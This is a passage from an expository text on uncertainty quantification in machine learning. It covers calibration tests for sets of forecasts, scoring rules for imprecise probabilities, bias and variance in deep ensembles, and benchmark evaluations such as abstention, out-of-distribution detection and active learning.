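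A harder experiment had ten members and ten classes. The true distribution lay 1%, 10% or 20% of the way from the edge of the set towards certainty about one class. The new test's false alarm rate stayed within the intended level, and it missed fewer invalid sets than the old test. The exception in both experiments was the kernel calibration error, one of four error estimates tested, which gave noisy results and made the test less powerful.

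They then applied the test to ensembles and dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It rejected more often on CIFAR-100, and the dropout networks were less well calibrated than the ensembles. The verdicts depended heavily on the choice of error estimate. The estimate based on log loss led to the fewest rejections, possibly because the networks had been trained with log loss. An examiner who tries several estimates and reports only one could therefore influence the verdict, so it is best to choose the estimate in advance.

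A set can pass a test for a calibrated mixture without ever containing the true probability. In the town with the barometer, the chance of rain is 50% on half of the mornings and 10% on the others. Suppose one ensemble member always predicts 20% and another always predicts 40%. The range from 20% to 40% excludes the true probability every morning, but an equal mixture always predicts 30%, which is calibrated because it is the base rate. Any set that contains the base rate for every input has a calibrated mixture, however poor its members are.

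The published procedure might still reject this set. If the extra network sees the barometer, the proper loss is lower for forecasts of 40% on low mornings and 20% on high ones, because they are closer to the truth. But they are still 10 points off, so the test would find them miscalibrated. With a large γ, the procedure would select the calibrated 30% instead. Whether it rejects the set therefore depends on γ, and rejection would be correct as a test of validity but wrong as a test of the stated hypothesis.

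The test can't detect sets that are too wide, because adding one member that always predicts 0% and another that always predicts 100% guarantees that a calibrated mixture exists. Test results should therefore be reported with the average width of the sets.

If several people have labelled each input, an examiner can check directly whether the set contains the distribution of their labels. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) did this on CIFAR-10H and three other datasets in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. On CIFAR-10H, methods whose sets contained the label distribution more often also produced larger sets. When labels are scarce, the mixture test is easier to run, but only a failed test gives much evidence about validity.

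### Scoring a set of forecasts

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) prove in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no strictly proper loss for sets of probabilities exists if the score is a single real number. Such a loss would make the test unnecessary, because forecasters would have a reason to report their set honestly.

The Brier score gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose a forecaster can report either a single probability, scored as usual, or the range from 30% to 70%, which has a loss of c whether or not it rains. If c is 0.25 or more, reporting 50% always does at least as well as reporting the range, so nobody has a reason to prefer the range. If c is less than 0.25, a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 50% does better by falsely reporting the range.

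The same dilemma arises if the range gets different losses, a if it rains and b if it doesn't. If √a + √b is at least 1, some single probability does at least as well on both outcomes. If it is less than 1, someone with a precise belief gains by reporting the range. The cause is much the same as for second-order forecasts, because every report on a single yes-or-no outcome amounts to a pair of losses, and single probabilities already account for all the pairs that a proper loss can use.

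Later writers disagree about which assumption to give up. Seidenfeld and colleagues give up the single number and construct a strictly proper score that uses a second number to break ties in the first. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) keeps the single number and gives up strictness, so an honest report need not score better than every alternative.

Two more recent papers consider the person who will use the forecast. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) has the decision maker announce how they will combine the probabilities in a reported set, for example by averaging them or preparing for the worst case. An ordinary proper loss can then encourage an honest set if the combining rule is chosen at random. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) defines properness for sets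 relative to a decision problem. It finds that properness and calibration, which agree for precise forecasts, can conflict for sets.

The random combining rule seems the most promising of these for training, because it needs only one outcome per case. But it works by changing what it asks the forecaster to minimise. It assumes that the forecaster already has a set of probabilities and resolves indecision in the way the decision maker announces, whereas a neural network trained on outcomes does not start with such a set.

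### Simulations with known probabilities

In a simulation, the examiner knows every true probability and can draw as many training sets as needed, so they can test the spread itself. One useful measure is how often the central 90% of Q contains the true probability.

The visitor starts from a flat prior and records the weather on ten mornings in the town, where it rains 30% of the time. Over many sets of ten mornings, the central 90% of the visitor's Beta distribution, Q, contains 30% about 92% of the time. It misses 30% only when none of the mornings is rainy or at least six are. If the visitor multiplies both Beta parameters by 100, the mean stays the same but Q becomes about ten times narrower, and its central 90% never contains 30%. The simulation easily distinguishes the two reports, which no loss on the next morning's weather could do.

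A second comparison uses the reference distribution, the spread of forecasts from networks retrained on fresh data. In 2024, Jürgens and colleagues compared it with each network's Q at 100 evenly spaced inputs. They measured the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small distance shows that the reported spread matches how much forecasts vary between training sets for that design and sample size, but the forecasts could still be far from the truth.

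Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman use a more detailed version that separates two sources of variation. Networks differ because they were trained on different data, and because training itself involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples. By the law of total variance,

total variance = average variance between training runs on the same data + variance between data sets of the average forecast.

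One simulation used 20 data sets, with ten networks trained on each. An ordinary deep ensemble trains all its networks on the same data, so it can only capture variation from randomness in training, not variation from the choice of data. In the simulation, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was well below the total from both sources. Ensembles trained on resampled versions of one data set should come closer, but they also underestimated the total in these experiments.

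Fresh data sets are rarely available outside a simulation. Jiménez and colleagues suggest dividing a real data set into parts that don't overlap and training a model on each part. But each part is much smaller than the whole, so the forecasts vary more than they would if each model were trained on a data set of the original size. If 10,000 coin tosses are divided into 20 equal parts, an estimate from one part has 20 times the variance of an estimate from all the tosses. An examiner would have to correct for this, and the right correction for a neural network isn't known.

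### The bias that a spread leaves out

Networks can also share an error, which their spread doesn't reveal. Jiménez and colleagues count this shared error as epistemic, because more data or a better model could remove it. The expected squared error of a forecast then has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance.

Training a large network on limited data requires regularisation, such as stopping early or keeping the weights small. This makes the fitted curve smoother than the true one, so the network's bias may not be negligible even though it can represent almost any function.

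Jiménez and colleagues designed a simulation to show how an ensemble can report errors in its fit as noise. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where there is a lot. On the left, the ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Each network also predicts the noise level, and the networks accounted for their errors by predicting more noise. The ensemble therefore reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the opposite was true.

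To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose that at some input the noise has variance 1 and the networks' average forecast is 2 units too high. The variance of their forecasts is 0.75 between data sets and 0.25 between training runs.

| Source of error | True contribution | What a deep ensemble reports |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | about 5, as aleatoric |
| Squared bias | 4 | included in the noise |
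| Variance between data sets | 0.75 | little or nothing |
| Variance between training runs | 0.25 | 0.25, as epistemic |

Better knowledge could remove 5 of the 6 units of squared error, but the ensemble reports only 0.25 as epistemic. A user would conclude that collecting more data is hardly worthwhile.

According to Jiménez and colleagues, no second-order method can include the bias, because that would require knowing the true probabilities. This seems too strong as a claim about beliefs, because a Bayesian whose prior allows for rapid oscillations would remain unsure about the left side of the curve until the data settled it. The claim is convincing for the networks people train in practice, whose priors or regularisation are chosen mostly for convenience. Held-out data can also reveal some biases. If a network's forecasts are too high for an identifiable group of inputs, the average error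 in that group will show it.

Hoarau describes epistemic calibration as complementary to this argument, because the two papers define bias differently. Hoarau compares a forecast with the frequency among cases that received the same report, while Jiménez and colleagues compare it with the true probability for each input. The almanac reader who says 30% every morning has no bias by Hoarau's definition but is 20 points off every time by Jiménez and colleagues' definition. A model that passes Hoarau's test may therefore still have the bias that concerns Jiménez and colleagues.

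For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, comparing several uncertainty methods, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The last recommendation suits deep ensembles, which leave out two of the three epistemic terms in the table, but it doesn't suit every method. Deep evidential regression can label most of the noise as epistemic, and a large penalty can keep an evidential classifier's Q wide however much data it is trained on. Jiménez and colleagues also found that Bayesian methods with richer posteriors gave higher epistemic estimates when data were scarce, which they attribute to a failure to learn the underlying process. An engineer should therefore check in a simulation whether a method overestimates or underestimates epistemic uncertainty before treating its estimates as lower bounds.

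### Uncertainty measures derived from proper losses

Many tests need one number per case rather than a whole distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* derives such numbers from a proper loss. If a forecaster believes Q and reports Q's mean, the total uncertainty is the loss they expect. It is the sum of an epistemic part, which is how much they expect learning θ to reduce that loss, and an aleatoric part, which is the loss they expect to remain.

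Each proper loss gives its own three measures. Log loss gives the entropy measures, whose epistemic part is also called mutual information, and the Brier score gives variances. Right-or-wrong accuracy gives an epistemic measure that is new to machine learning, according to the paper. This measure is zero when all the plausible forecasts agree with the mean forecast about the most probable class. Otherwise, its size depends on how often forecasts disagree with the mean and how strongly those that disagree favour another class.

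The table shows the epistemic part for three second-order forecasts, each an even split between two probabilities.

| Q | Mean | Log loss | Brier score | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.160 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 0.45 or 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Log loss and the Brier score rank the second forecast as more uncertain than the third because its two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.9, are further apart than the third's, 0.45 and 0.65. Right-or-wrong accuracy reverses the order, because learning the true probability could change a yes-or-no prediction for the third forecast but not for the second.

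Both orders are valid. A doctor who must tell a patient the size of a risk has more to learn in the second case, while one who only has to choose the more likely diagnosis has more to learn in the third. The paper concludes that no single measure is best and that the choice should depend on the task. However, its measures describe whatever Q the model reports, so a dishonest Q gives misleading numbers under every loss.

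### Tests on practical tasks

Nobody can observe the correct spread on real data, so researchers usually judge uncertainty methods by how well they help with a task. The three standard tasks are abstaining on the most uncertain cases, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and choosing which cases people should label next.

To test abstention, the examiner ranks the cases by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones, and measures the average loss on the rest. Repeating this for every share of removed cases gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the test result. The best ranking puts the cases with the highest expected loss first. If the model's Q is right, ranking by total uncertainty does this, provided total uncertainty is calculated with the same loss that the examiner uses to measure performance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* proves a result of this kind and finds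 the same pattern in experiments.

The choice of loss can change the ranking of inputs by total uncertainty only when there are three or more classes. Suppose one photograph has class probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another has 60%, 20% and 20%. If the model predicts the most likely class and only errors count, the first photograph is riskier, with a 50% chance of error compared with 40%. Under log loss the second is riskier, with an expected loss of 0.95 compared with 0.69. With two classes, all three measures of total uncertainty give the same ranking, because each rises as the mean forecast approaches 50%.

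Total uncertainty depends only on the mean of Q, since the expected loss of reporting the mean doesn't change with the spread. An abstention test that ranks cases by total uncertainty therefore can't check the spread. A model that is certain of 0.5 would abstain from the same cases as one that reports an even split between 0.1 and 0.9. This may be why a single ordinary network was highly competitive when Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet. Some ensemble-based methods beat it, while evidential methods consistently did worse.

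The test on unfamiliar inputs usually uses epistemic uncertainty. The examiner calculates the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Mutual information did best in the experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. Hofman, Damke and colleagues used photographs of textures and of plants and animals to test networks trained on ImageNet. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed the single network, and evidential methods were again among the worst.

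As with evidential classifiers, a good result shows only that a method ranks inputs usefully. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always hard to classify. A network may correctly recognise a dog drawn in an unusual style, and an honest spread for that drawing could be narrow. Jiménez and colleagues add that the score depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones, as well as on the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

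Choosing data to label ought to be the fairest test of epistemic uncertainty, because new labels can reduce it but not aleatoric uncertainty. The tester trains the model on a small labelled set, adds labels for the cases where the model is most uncertain, retrains it, and repeats. Better-chosen cases should raise accuracy faster. The evidence is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* reports that the epistemic measure based on right-or-wrong accuracy consistently did best. Hofman, Damke and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, found that total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and consistently better on two collections of tabular data.

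In the tabular experiments, models started with 1,000 labelled cases and selected 1,000 more for labelling in each of ten rounds. No uncertainty method beat an ordinary network that selected the cases where its two most probable classes were closest in probability, and most didn't beat random selection. Networks with recalibrated probabilities, which report no spread, performed best. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better than the ordinary network, but mainly because they are more accurate. Even with randomly selected cases, they matched the ordinary network that selected its own.

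Hofman, Damke and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty helps because it is high near the boundary between classes, where new labels are informative. This might also reconcile the two studies, because the right-or-wrong epistemic measure is above zero only when plausible forecasts disagree about the top class, which happens mostly near that boundary. Both successful measures would then work by finding borderline cases, whether or not the size of the spread is right. Hofman, Damke and colleagues also raise the possibility that epistemic uncertainty is the right guide in principle but current estimates of it are too poor to help.
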